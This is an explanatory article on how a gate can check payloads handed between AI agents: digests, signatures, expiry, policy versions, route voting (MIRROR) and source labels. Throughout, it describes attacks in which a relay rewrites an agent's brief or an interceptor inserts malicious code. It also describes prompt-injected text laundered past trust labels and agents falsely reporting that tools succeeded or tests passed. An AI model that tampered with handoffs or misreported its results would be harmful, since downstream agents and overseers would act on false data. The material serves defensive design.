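# How an AI agent can check a payload from another agent before using it: integrity, source, recipient, expiry and policy version

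## What is handed over between agents, and what a gate decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The model reads some text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next action. Companies now often divide a job among several agents, so that one gathers facts, another writes and a third moves money. In each handoff, one agent passes another a payload, which can be text, data, a file or a link to a file.

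A language model may act on anything it reads, so a payload should be checked before the receiving model sees it. Ordinary code can do much of this checking without interpreting the content. It can check whether the bytes have changed since the sender signed them, whether the labels recording the content's sources are still attached, whether the receiving agent is allowed to use the payload, whether the payload has expired, and whether the sender worked under rules compatible with the receiver's. The program that runs these checks is called the gate. The extra information it needs travels with the payload in a structured record called an envelope.

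### From the agent that writes to the agent that reads

Suppose a research agent looks up a supplier's price for some equipment and sends the quote, 48,200 euros, to a writing agent, which will put it into a purchase proposal. The research agent drew on an email from the supplier, who is outside the company, and a record in the company's own finance system. The writing agent sees only what the research agent sends, not the email or the record.

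Most real pipelines have more stages than this. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a pipeline in which only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request. The orchestrator writes a brief, and a relay delivers it to two workers and to a merger, the agent that turns the workers' proposals into a final decision. In one condition, the relay was a language model that shortened the brief to at most 120 words, much as real middleware shortens long messages to save space. In another, it was an attacker's script that rewrote only one requirement. The workers and the merger never see the original request, so they have nothing to compare the brief with.

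The path is longer still when the agents belong to different organisations. Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol*, propose a design that works like email. The sending agent gives its message to its own organisation's server, which signs it and looks up the other organisation's server. The receiving server verifies the message and keeps it in an inbox until the receiving agent fetches it. That agent may be offline when the message arrives, and by the time it comes back, a different process may be running under the same name. TLS, the encryption used for web connections, protects data only while it travels over a connection. The design therefore stores the signature with the message, so the reader can check it long after the connection has closed, provided the sender's public key is still available and trusted.

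A program can only check what it can parse, which is a problem for agents that write to each other in free prose. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026), which studies agents that search for trading signals, replaces the prose with typed records. Each record has exactly one receiver and three parts: an envelope that identifies and routes the message, a body that holds the content, and a block that records whether the message belongs to a settled or a provisional state of the system. The structure did not improve accuracy, as the forecasting model did equally well with free text containing the same information. But it lets software check the messages against a schema and replay them, which is all a gate requires.

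### Five ways for a handoff to go wrong

A relay can alter a payload in transit. If it changes 48,200 to 42,800, the message is still well-formed, and the writing agent has no reason to doubt it. Chen and colleagues distinguish this tampering from loss, where a summariser drops or weakens a requirement without ill intent. The final decision may look equally wrong in both cases, but the remedies differ. Writing requirements out explicitly helps against loss but does little against a well-formed forgery. A signature exposes the forgery but does not reveal requirements that were already missing when the payload was signed.

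Content can lose its source label when one agent passes it to another. Suppose the research agent pastes a sentence from the supplier's email into its message without the "external, untrusted" label. To the writing agent, the outsider's words now appear to come from the research agent. This matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to steer any model that reads it. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes the result as laundering, in which one compromised agent can pass invented facts or invented authority to every agent downstream.

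A payload can also reach the wrong agent. The finance record in the example is only for the writing agent. An orchestrator that copies every message to every agent would also send it to the auditing agent, with its contents and labels intact.

A message may arrive late or twice, and a second delivery need not be an attack. The A2A protocol, an open standard for messages between agents, can notify a client about a task by calling a web address the client has registered. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that the specification requires at least one delivery attempt and permits duplicates. Lateness is harder to spot, because a result can go out of date while remaining correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, give an example in which a simulation agent is still working on a cooling-plate design called G18 when the design agent produces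 G19. The simulation results are still valid for G18, but they cannot simply be filed as evidence about G19.

Finally, the rules can change between sending and receiving. The research agent wrote its message under version 3.2 of the company's policy. If the company has since stopped allowing supplier emails to go to writing agents, the writing agent should not use the message, even though it is genuine, unexpired and correctly addressed.

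### The gate as a function of six inputs

All five problems call for a decision at the same place, just before the payload enters the receiving model's context. The gate that makes the decision is a function:

`gate(payload, envelope, keys, policy, time, accepted) → (verdict, reasons)`

The payload and the envelope come from outside. The receiving side supplies everything else the gate uses: the public keys it trusts, the policy document it applies, the time on its clock, and the record of messages it has already accepted. Each gate protects one agent, and the operator sets that agent's name in the gate's configuration, where no message can change it.

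Listing the inputs makes the gate deterministic. A gate that read the system clock or fetched the current policy over the network while running could accept a message on one run and refuse it on the next. If the surrounding code instead reads the clock once, fixes the policy text and takes a snapshot of the accepted messages, anyone who keeps those inputs can run the gate again a year later and get the same verdict. Ghosh makes it an explicit goal of his own protocol that any two conforming verifiers reach the same verdict on the same inputs. This is harder than it sounds, because two parsers can interpret the same text differently.

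A gate either accepts or refuses a payload, and its reasons matter nearly as much as the verdict, because an expired message calls for a fresh copy while a bad signature calls for an investigation. Ghosh's verifier also lists any checks the caller skipped, for instance by supplying no record of earlier messages. A result with skipped checks may be used for an audit, but nobody may act on it. This rule is sensible because an unreported skipped check looks the same as one that passed. A gate should also fail closed, which means refusing whenever it cannot complete a check.

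A deterministic check suits a gate better than asking a language model whether the message looks all right, mainly because a model judge has to read the payload, and text in the payload can influence the judge as it would the receiving agent. Comparing two digests avoids this risk because it doesn't involve interpreting the text. Chen and colleagues also provide some evidence from running a deterministic verifier and a model judge over the same recorded runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The verifier caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, and the model judge caught 59.0%. Those figures are for final decisions checked against a list of requirements, so they don't carry over directly to envelopes.

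### What has to be trusted

A gate's verdict is reliable only if the operator can trust the gate's code, the keys, the clock and the policy store. The record of accepted messages needs the same protection as the code, since anyone who can erase an entry can present an old message as new. The operator does not have to trust the model in either agent, because a model that is wrong or under an attacker's control does not change what the gate computes.

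To avoid having to trust the sender's model, the system must handle signing keys carefully. Chen and colleagues put all signing and verification in ordinary program code and checked every request to their models byte by byte to confirm that the signing key never appeared in a prompt. Ghosh assumes a stronger attacker, who fully controls the sending agent and can also record, replay and redirect traffic. He therefore uses a separate signing service that the agent can call but cannot control. The service itself sets the message's identifier, time and nonce (a value used only once), and refuses to sign unless the "from" field matches the agent that is calling. A hijacked agent can still get messages with bad content signed, but it cannot get a signature in another agent's name or with a false time.

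Ghosh also assumes that the signer's and receiver's clocks differ by no more than the length of the window in which the receiver accepts messages. He requires all copies of a receiving agent to share one record of accepted messages, since otherwise one copy could accept a message that another had already used.

Longer paths depend on more systems and people. The email-like design of Qiu and colleagues also relies on the internet's naming system, on the authorities that issue web certificates, and on the people who run the servers at both ends, who hold the signing keys and can open the inboxes. None of these designs protects against a stolen private key or a mistake by the sender. If the research agent misreads the email and writes 84,200, the signing service will sign that figure.

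### What A2A and MCP leave open

Agent2Agent (A2A), the obvious candidate among standard protocols for carrying this information, appears to cover only part of it. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026. According to a builder's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the project, A2A standardises four things: the agent card, which describes an agent and how to reach it; the task; the message, which is made of parts; and the artifact, which a task produces. Chen and colleagues report that A2A allows signatures on agent cards but defines no integrity fields for messages, parts or artifacts.

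Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields in each object that agents exchange. A message has an identifier, optional links to a conversation and to tasks, a role that marks it as coming from the client or the server, its parts, free-form metadata and a list of extensions. A part holds text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, along with a file name, a media type and metadata. An artifact adds a name and a description to its parts. The agent card has a field for signatures, but messages, parts and artifacts have no dedicated field for a digest, a signature, permitted recipients, an expiry time or a policy version. A part that holds a web address is the most exposed, because the file at that address can change after the message is sent and nothing in the part would reveal the change.

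A2A requires encrypted web addresses in production and supports several standard ways for agents to authenticate themselves, which establish who is on the other end of the connection. Ghumare notes that signing a card protects the card's integrity but does not establish whether the organisation behind the key should be given the work. The free-form metadata and the extensions can also carry an envelope, if both sides agree on one. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an account by engineers at the cloud data company Eon, reports that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check the answer. The engineers would still choose A2A again.

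The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data sources, and what a tool returns often ends up in the next handoff. The July 2026 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires every request to state a protocol version, but that version identifies the message format, not the policy under which the content was produced. A server may include its name in a result, but the official MCP Python reference calls that name "self-reported and unverified" and rules it out for security purposes. In the November 2025 MCP schema (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a link to a resource can carry an address, a media type and a size, but it has no field for a digest. Source labels were still a proposal in March 2026, when a draft MCP blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) described a plan to attach sensitivity and attribution to responses.

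The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity and verification controls as a separate threat category. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls for careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools. For now, then, an operator who wants the five checks has to define an envelope and run a gate on top of the protocol.

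### The envelope of the supplier quote

In the invented example, the payload is a small data record with an amount, 48200, and a currency, EUR. It travels with the envelope below, which leaves out the date and time zone that a real envelope would include with each time.

| Field | Value in the example | What the gate uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A random value, used once | Recognising a repeated message |
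| Sender | Research agent | Choosing the public key to check against |
| Recipient | Writing agent | Confirming that the message is for this agent |
| Payload digest | SHA-256 of the payload's canonical bytes | Detecting any change to the payload |
| Source label: supplier email | External, untrusted; may go to the writing and auditing agents | Tracking origin and trust; limiting recipients |
| Source label: finance record | Internal, trusted; may go to the writing agent only | Tracking origin and trust; limiting recipients |
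| Issued | 10:00:00 | Judging the message's age |
| Expires | 10:15:00 | Refusing late delivery |
| Policy version | 3.2, with the digest of the policy's text | Comparing the sender's rules with the receiver's |
| Signature | Made with the research agent's private key, which its signing service holds | Detecting any change to the fields above |

The signature covers every field except itself, as it does in the designs of Ghosh and of Qiu and colleagues. A relay that moved the expiry to 10:45:00, or added the auditing agent to the finance record's list, would invalidate the signature. The payload sits outside the envelope, and the digest links the two. If someone changes the amount, the digest no longer matches, and changing the digest to fit makes the signature fail. Ghosh also makes his envelope a closed object, so a single unknown field invalidates the message.

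## Checking that the bytes are unchanged and who signed them

The integrity check establishes that the received payload is byte for byte the one the sender signed, and that the holder of a particular key signed it.

### From text to a digest

The gate must first parse the payload strictly, because JSON, the text format most agent protocols use for structured data, allows some texts to be read in more than one way. A record might give the amount twice, as 48200 and then as 42800, and one parser may keep the first value while another keeps the last. If the gate hashed one reading and the writing agent used the other, the check would pass without covering the value the agent used. Ghosh's verifier refuses such a text before running any other check. It also refuses invalid character encodings, integers beyond ±(2⁵³ − 1) and objects nested more than 128 levels deep.

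Next, the gate produces the canonical bytes. Two programs can write the same quote in different ways:

`{ "currency": "EUR", "amount": 48200 }`

`{"amount":48200,"currency":"EUR"}`

The two lines above hold the same data in different bytes, so a hash function would give them unrelated digests. If a relay parsed the first line and wrote out the second, the payload would fail the hash check even though its data had not changed. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785) gives a rule that assigns one byte string to each record. The rule removes the spaces between elements and sorts the field names at every level, but leaves lists in their original order. It writes numbers and strings as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5, and encodes the result in UTF-8. Both lines become the second one, which is 33 bytes long.

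The rule has two practical limits. It treats every number as a 64-bit double-precision value, a format that cannot represent every large integer. The integers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 therefore produce the same canonical bytes, and a relay could swap one for the other undetected. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings, and Ghosh's limit on integers also prevents this. The rule also leaves accented letters unchanged. Unicode can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two versions look alike on screen but hash differently. A relay that converts one into the other will cause the receiving agent to refuse the payload, which is safer than accepting an altered one.

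Files and plain text need no canonical form, so the gate can hash the bytes as they arrive. If the payload is a link, the gate should fetch the file once, hash it and pass on those same bytes, since a second fetch could return a different file.

The gate then computes the 32-byte SHA-256 digest. NIST, the US standards agency that defines SHA-256, expects any change to a message to change the digest with very high probability. NIST also considers it computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest.

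Suppose a relay changes 48,200 to 42,800. The canonical bytes are now `{"amount":42800,"currency":"EUR"}`, which differ from the original in two characters. Their digest does not match the one in the envelope, so the gate rejects the payload and records the mismatch as the reason.

### Why the digest needs a signature

A digest on its own detects accidental changes, such as when a file is truncated or a summariser rewrites a sentence. It doesn't stop an attacker, because anyone can compute a SHA-256 digest without a secret. If the relay alters the quote, it can compute a new digest and write it into the envelope, and the comparison will succeed.

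The signature closes this gap. It covers the envelope, including the digest, and only the holder of the private key can make it. The gate removes the signature field from the envelope, produces the canonical bytes of the rest and verifies the signature over them with the sender's public key. The two comparisons catch different kinds of tampering:

| What the relay does | Digest comparison | Signature check |
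|---|---|---|
| Changes the amount only | Fails | Passes |
| Changes the amount and updates the digest | Passes | Fails |
| Does the same, then signs with its own key in the research agent's name | Passes | Fails, because the gate uses the research agent's key |
| Does the same, then signs in its own name | Passes | Passes only if the operator has registered a key for the relay |

In the last row, a registered relay has sent a message of its own, and the signature correctly identifies the relay as the sender. The gate must then use its policy to decide whether a relay may supply prices.

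The third row depends on where the gate gets the public key. If the gate took the key from the envelope, the relay could insert its own key, and the forged signature would verify. To prevent this, the operator pins the keys by recording in advance which public key belongs to which sender. Ghosh's envelopes identify the key only by name. The verifier looks up that name in the receiver's own list and refuses the message if the name isn't on it. The gate must also use the key registered for the sender named in the envelope. If it tried every key it knew, the auditing agent could sign messages in the research agent's name.

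Both checks must finish before the payload reaches the model. Rundgren and colleagues require an application to parse the data, check it against the system's rules and verify the signature before acting on the data, and to abort if any step fails.

### Shared keys and separate keys

A signature is not the only way to add a secret to a digest. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, define a tag that two parties can make and check with one shared secret key, K:

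`HMAC(K, text) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text))`

Here H is the hash function, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and ipad and opad are two fixed strings. The sender combines the key with ipad and hashes the result together with the text, then combines the key with opad and hashes that together with the first hash. A relay without the key cannot compute the tag for an altered envelope.

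Anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also make one. If the research, writing and auditing agents share a key, a valid tag shows that one of the three produced the message, but not which one. Giving each pair of agents its own key narrows the possible senders to two, but ten agents then need 45 keys. Even then, the writing agent could invent a quote and claim that the research agent had sent it, and an outside investigator would have no way to tell.

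With digital signatures, each agent signs with its own private key, and everyone else needs only the matching public key to check the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) notes that a recipient can therefore show a signature to a third party as evidence of who made it. Ed25519 is a common choice and belongs to a family of schemes that NIST approves. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies it and includes an example implementation and test values.

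Ed25519 works with points on a curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Everyone knows a fixed point B. The signer has a secret number a and publishes the point A = aB as the public key. Recovering a from A is infeasible. To sign a message, the signer derives a second secret number r from the private key and the message, and computes three values:

- R = rB
- k = a hash of R, A and the message
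- S = r + ka, reduced modulo the number of points that B generates

The signature is the pair (R, S), which takes 64 bytes. The verifier recomputes k and checks that SB = R + kA. The equation holds for a genuine signature because (r + ka)B = rB + k(aB). Changing the message changes k, and only someone who knows the secret scalar a can find a new S to match. Neither signing nor verifying is random, so the check suits a deterministic gate.

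Every curve used with this equation has a point that acts as zero. If a receiver pinned that point as a public key, anyone could forge a signature for any message by setting R to the same point and S to 0, because the equation would always hold. Many software libraries do not guard against this. Ghosh's verifier rejects this key and a few others with similar defects.

Chen and colleagues used both methods on the same data. In their experiments, the orchestrator sent its workers a manifest, which is a list of the user's requirements. The surrounding program signed and checked it with a single HMAC key. This is enough when one trusted program does both jobs, but the key can't identify individual agents or be given to an outside verifier. The researchers later re-signed all 832 stored manifests with separate Ed25519 keys and repeated every check. Every verdict stayed the same, including the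 refusal of all 171 manifests that the attacker's script had rewritten. They also tested 900 one-byte changes and 600 signatures made with another agent's key, and all of them failed verification. These results follow from the mathematics, so they mainly show that the code was correct. When manifests were unsigned, the same rewriting led to a harmful decision in 79.2% of runs with Qwen3-8B.

### What the signature has to cover

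Suppose the research agent signed only the payload digest. A relay could leave the 48,200 unchanged and change the label on the supplier's email from untrusted to trusted. It could also add a recipient, extend the expiry time, change the policy version from 3.2 to a newer one, or put a fresh nonce on a message that the writing agent had already accepted. The digest and signature would still verify, and the remaining four checks would run correctly on forged inputs.

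A single signature over the whole envelope, including the payload's digest, shows that the signer issued the payload and the other fields together. If they were signed separately, a relay could combine the payload from one genuine message with the labels and expiry from another, and each signature would still be valid.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) applies the same principle to an agent's actions. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact request. The pass ties the digest of the request's content to the agent's identity, its authority and the approval's validity period. Just before the request goes out, a trusted component rebuilds the request from the content about to be sent, and a gate compares the result with the pass. A different file or destination needs a new approval. In a test with 4,800 writes to cloud storage, the bytes that Wang later retrieved matched the approved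 digests. A handoff needs the same care, because hashing one copy of a payload and passing the model another does not verify what the model receives.

A message can also contain material that the signature does not cover. In Ghosh's draft for carrying his messages over A2A, the signed message is one part of an A2A message, and its signature does not cover the other parts. A relay could add a part containing plain-text instructions and leave the signed part intact. The gate should therefore pass on only the content that the signature covers.

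The signature must also fix what kind of record it belongs to. Ghosh's signing service uses one key for messages, for grants (which permit an agent to make certain requests) and for checkpoints (which record the state of its log). If a grant and a message could ever have the same signed bytes, someone could present a signed grant as a message. Ghosh prevents this with a type tag:

`signed bytes = canonical(record without its signature, plus "t": type)`

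The type tag is `pcm.message.v0` for a message and `pcm.grant.v0` for a grant. The tag is never sent with the record. The verifier adds the tag for the kind of record it expects and rejects any record that already has a "t" field, so the sender cannot choose the tag. With strict parsing, different records always have different canonical bytes, so the tags distinguish messages from grants. Checkpoints need no tag because they contain line breaks, which never appear unescaped in canonical JSON. For the supplier quote, the signing service would add a tag such as `handoff-envelope-1` before signing, and the gate would add the same tag before verifying.

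### When a relay may legitimately read the traffic

Most agents already communicate over TLS, which also detects changes made in transit. But a relay is an endpoint of the TLS connection, so it decrypts the message, routes or shortens it, and encrypts it again for the next link. The sending agent has a secure connection to the relay but cannot tell what the relay did to the message. Chen and colleagues note that mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, has the same limit because it ends at each hop.

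In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) design for agents that communicate through a third party's gateway or message broker that is authorised to decrypt the traffic. They accept that signatures made by the sender and checked by the receiver would solve the problem, and they call them the better choice wherever the keys are already in place. Their objection is that somebody has to create, store and replace the private keys in agent frameworks run by different organisations, and the components of those frameworks tend to leak what they hold. A separate signing service, like Ghosh's, keeps the keys away from the models, but somebody still has to run it and distribute the public keys.

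### MIRROR and the vote among routes

MIRROR uses no keys. It sends the same message over several routes, which are separately addressed channels such as different gateways, brokers or regions, and accepts the message only if most routes deliver the same digest. In its threat model, the attacker can read, change, delay or drop anything on the routes it controls, and can recompute digests to match, but has no access to the other routes.

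The experiments used five routes. The sending agent's model writes one message, and ordinary code puts it into canonical form and computes its SHA-256 digest. Three routes carry the message with its digest, and two carry only the digest, which saves bandwidth. The receiver waits for a fixed time and then counts the digests. A route that delivers nothing still counts towards the total of five, so an attacker cannot lower the threshold by holding messages back. If at least three routes deliver the same digest, the receiver takes the message from a route whose copy matches it, and otherwise it refuses the message. The receiver has to hash the copy itself, because a hostile route could send the right digest with the wrong message.

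Lun and colleagues prove that if an attacker controls fewer than half of the routes, the receiver will not accept an altered message, except with negligible probability. The theorem covers any odd number of routes, 2t + 1, of which t + 1 carry the full message and t carry only the digest. It assumes that the sender and receiver are honest, that the honest routes deliver identical bytes, and that the attacker cannot find a second message with the same digest as the original. Whenever a majority of routes agree, the receiver can also recover the original without calling the model again.

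The theorem holds because k − c routes are honest, which is more than k/2, and they all report the original message's digest, so no other digest can reach a majority. To deliver an altered message under that digest, the attacker would need to find a second message with the same digest, which the theorem assumes it cannot do. At least one honest copy gets through because t + 1 routes carry the full message and the attacker controls at most t routes.

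The protection fails once the attacker controls a majority of the routes. With three of the five, it can report the digest of an altered message three times and win the vote. Only two routes carry no message, so at least one of the attacker's three does, and the attacker can use it to deliver the altered message.

The same threshold determines whether an attacker can block traffic. Below it, the honest majority of routes still delivers the message, even if the hostile routes send conflicting digests or nothing. Ordinary failures also count toward the threshold, so five routes can withstand one hostile route and one broken one, but not one hostile route and two broken ones.

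All of this assumes that an attacker has to capture the routes one at a time. But several routes may run through one provider, and whoever controls that provider controls them all. Lun and colleagues sort the routes into groups that share a point of failure. The theorem holds only if the groups an attacker captures contain, in total, fewer than half of the routes. Five routes through one provider give no protection, while five split two, two and one across three providers survive the capture of any one provider but not of any two, which together control at least three routes. An operator can check the split when setting up the system, but only if the information about providers is right. Two companies may resell the same infrastructure without the operator knowing, which makes the real groups larger than they look.

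### What the MIRROR experiments found

Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR against an attacker that intercepts messages between agents and rewrites them. The original attack code was not public, so they rebuilt the attack from its published description, and they treat the success rates without a defence as indicative only. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker tried to shift the answer by four positions. On two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, it tried to insert a malicious function. Every compromised route carried the same forged message, which is the most effective way to attack a vote.

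On MBPP, with agents built in AutoGen, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. The theorem predicts this jump, and Lun and colleagues present the result as a check on their code rather than a discovery. Any success with only one or two routes would have pointed to a mistake in the canonical form or the routing.

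They then compared MIRROR with a model judge across four arrangements of agents, including a chain and a tree. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every programming task in AutoGen. In CAMEL, another framework, its success on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% depending on the arrangement. MIRROR reduced the rate to zero in every case, always with fewer than half of the routes compromised. The model judge also brought it close to zero, with an average of at most 0.4% for any combination of task set and framework, but in CAMEL it did so partly by blocking good messages:

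| Tasks | Harmless outputs the judge blocked in AutoGen | Harmless outputs the judge blocked in CAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0% | 10.2% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 40.9% |
| MBPP | 0% | 44.2% |

The often-quoted figure of 44.2% is therefore the worst of six results, three of which were zero, so we can't expect every model judge to block nearly half of all harmless outputs. But the wide spread is a problem for operators, who would have to measure the rate again for each new system.

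A separate test measured token use with a third framework, MetaGPT, and Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes and a provider charges for. The judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system. MIRROR used no extra tokens because it never calls a model to inspect a message. It also reduced the attack's success rate from 90% on HumanEval and 100% on MBPP to zero, while the judge stopped only some of the attacks. MIRROR does add network traffic, and it has to wait for enough routes to answer. Lun and colleagues did not measure that delay.

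The main gap in the evidence is that the routes were not really separate. They were parallel requests inside one program and used the same backend. By the paper's own rule, this setup gives no protection against an attacker who controls the backend. The experiments show that the vote works when the attacker holds a minority of routes, but not that real providers fail independently. For the same reason, they could not measure how often honest routes would disagree by accident and block a good message. They also did not compare MIRROR with signatures, its most obvious competitor.

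MIRROR's software also retires any route that disagrees with the majority, which could help an attacker. An attacker who cannot alter an honest route might flood it with traffic until it misses the deadline and the system retires it. Doing this repeatedly could leave the attacker with a majority of the remaining routes. Lun and colleagues claim no benefit from retiring routes, and their theorem does not rely on it.

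Signatures are clearly stronger for an operator who can manage keys, because they can reveal tampering with only a single route. MIRROR makes sense mainly where organisations can't agree on keys but have independent routes between them. This may be uncommon, since arranging several independent providers also takes coordination.

### Genuine messages with false content

Neither a signature nor a vote among routes can show that a message is true. The signing service would sign a misread price such as 84,200, and five uncompromised routes would deliver it unchanged. A language model can also report that a tool succeeded when the tool failed.

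An attacker can get past a signature check by corrupting the content before it is signed. Chen and colleagues planted text that corrupted the orchestrator's list of requirements while the orchestrator was still writing it. When they checked the 129 signed manifests from these runs, every signature was valid, with both HMAC and Ed25519, because nobody had altered the manifests after signing.

Ghosh requires evidence for certain claims in addition to the signature. If an agent reports that its software tests passed, the receiver looks for a log entry written by the separate program that ran them, and never counts the agent's own report as proof. A genuine log entry can still be out of date if someone changed the code after the tests passed.

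## Checking that source labels survive the handoff

The research agent can misstate its sources even if nobody tampers with the message. Suppose it uses the supplier's email and the finance record but lists only the finance record. Its signing service signs the incomplete list, every digest matches, and the writing agent receives the supplier's figure labeled as company data. The source-label check catches the omission by comparing the payload's labels with the labels on every input used to produce it.

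### What a label records and how labels combine

A source label has four parts:

- The origin, such as the supplier's mailbox or the company's finance system.
- The digest of the source, which ties the label to one exact email or record.
- The trust level, which comes from an ordered list in the operator's policy. The example uses only two levels, untrusted and trusted.
- The verification status, which records whether anyone has confirmed a particular claim in the source.

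Whether a source is trusted is separate from whether its claim has been verified. A buyer may confirm a price from an untrusted email by phoning the supplier, while a trusted colleague may write that the director has approved a purchase when nobody has confirmed the approval.

When an agent produces a payload from several inputs, the payload must carry all of their labels, and its trust level is the lowest of theirs. If S is the set of labels on a piece of data and t is its trust level, then:

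`(S₁, t₁) ⊔ (S₂, t₂) = (S₁ ∪ S₂, min(t₁, t₂))`

The supplier quote therefore carries the labels of both the email and the finance record and counts as untrusted. Likewise, a claim that rests on two others is verified only if both of them are.

This rule comes from information-flow control, the branch of computer security that tracks where data may go as a program processes it. Dorothy Denning gave the field its standard model in 1976. In her model, every piece of data belongs to a security class, and the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above both. The result of a computation belongs to the lowest class above all its inputs. For source labels, the ordering is:

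`(S₁, t₁) ⊑ (S₂, t₂)  exactly when  S₁ ⊆ S₂ and t₂ ≤ t₁`

A class is higher if it has more labels or less trust. The rule uses only unions and minimums, so agents get the same result whatever order they combine their sources in, even if they count a source twice. Labels can accumulate and trust can fall along a chain of agents, but no agent can remove labels or raise trust just by rewriting the text.

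Chen and colleagues summarise two systems from 2025 that apply the idea to single agents. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, tracks labels for confidentiality and integrity. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted data separate from the trusted instructions that decide which steps run, and enforces permissions in a deterministic interpreter. Both control the tool calls of one planner, whereas a handoff has to carry the labels to another agent.

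*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels every piece of data with its origin, and derived data inherits the origins of its inputs. The system adds each step to a record that it never rewrites, so a verifier can recheck a decision without running the agent again.

### The check as an algorithm

For this check, the envelope also needs an input list and a signed source record for each item on it. The list gives the digest of each item the model read before it wrote the payload. The source record contains the labels the item had when the agent received it. If an input was itself a payload from another agent, its source record contains all of that payload's labels. The gate can then check a long chain one handoff at a time, without fetching the original documents.

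The gate runs these steps:

```
if the input list is empty: refuse (no sources)

for each digest in the input list:
    find its source record and verify the signature
    if there is no record, or the signature fails: refuse (unresolved source)
    add the record's labels to the required set

for each label in the required set:
    find the envelope's label with the same origin and digest
    if there is none: refuse (missing label)
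    if its trust level or verification status is higher: refuse (label raised)

if the payload's trust level is above the lowest required level:
    refuse (payload raised)

otherwise: pass
```

Every step is a lookup or a comparison, so the same envelope, keys and policy always give the same verdict. The policy specifies which keys may sign records for which origins, since otherwise the supplier could label its own email as trusted. The gate matches the origin as well as the digest because identical files can arrive from two places. Extra labels are safe because they can only lower the payload's trust. An empty input list is more dangerous because the gate would then require no labels.

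In the example, the input list contains the email and the finance record. The table shows how the gate responds to four versions of the research agent's envelope.

| Labels in the envelope | Payload's trust level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finance record only | Trusted | Refuse: the email's label is missing |
| Both, with the email marked trusted | Trusted | Refuse: the email's trust level is too high |
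| Both, with the correct levels | Trusted | Refuse: the payload's level is above the email's |
| Both, with the correct levels | Untrusted | Pass |

In the first row, the research agent summarised the two sources but dropped the email's untrusted label. The gate finds the email's digest in the input list, looks up its label in the source record and refuses the payload. The research agent can then resend the same summary with the missing label added.

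Even if the quote passes the check in the last row, the policy may limit what the writing agent can do with it. For example, it might let untrusted figures appear in a proposal but not trigger a payment. Experiments with PACE suggest that checking how data is used matters a great deal. Li and colleagues compared versions of their system on 1,167 paired cases and attributed most of the security gain to the part that checks a call's effects against what the user authorised.

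Trust in a claim should sometimes rise, such as when the buyer phones the supplier and confirms the price. The buyer's confirmation should then become a separate signed record containing the email's digest and the claim the buyer checked. If the policy accepts the buyer's signature for that purpose, the gate can treat the price as verified, while the email's other claims keep their old status.

### Counting everything the model read

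The algorithm needs a correct input list, which is hard to get when a model writes the output. If a model writes a sentence after reading forty documents, nothing in the sentence reliably shows which documents influenced it, whereas an ordinary program's code shows which variables went into a sum.

An untrusted source can influence a payload even if none of its text appears there. Suppose the finance record contains three past prices, and the supplier's email leads the research agent to report only the highest. The payload then contains only trusted text, but the supplier chose which price the writing agent would see.

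The safest approach is to count everything in the model's context as an input. The program that assembles the context can hash each document, tool result and memory entry as it adds it, and write the input list without relying on the model. If the list is complete, the check may overstate what influenced the payload, but it can't miss an influence from any of those sources.

The list is complete only if labels also survive storage. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential forecast in its memory one day and puts it in a report three days later. If the memory stores only the text, the label disappears when the first session ends. The paper's auditing system, NeuroTaint, saves the labels with the text and restores them when the agent retrieves the text.

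The drawback of soundness is label creep, the steady accumulation of labels that have little to do with the output. After the research agent reads one untrusted web page, everything it writes in that context is labeled untrusted, even a figure copied exactly from the finance system. A policy that keeps untrusted data away from payments would then block most of the agent's work. Operators can limit label creep by starting a fresh context for each task, or by having code copy values straight from the finance system into the payload.

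Cai and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the problem can be. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks, and untrusted material is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive action in only half of them. As a baseline, they ran FIDES in a form that treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of influence. It flagged 106 of the 200 scenarios without such influence.

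The baseline also missed 92 of the other 200 scenarios, and a complete record of inputs should prevent such misses. But 40 of them were in four frameworks where the baseline flagged nothing, possibly because the labels never reached it. The result is better evidence about the drawbacks of broad labels than about whether the preservation rule is sound.

### Requiring quotes that code can find

A narrower method is to have the model support each item in the payload with a quote. Chen and colleagues do this for their manifests, which list user requirements. For each requirement, the model supplies a verbatim quote and a rule that code can test. Ordinary code then searches the original request for each quote and drops any item whose quote isn't there.

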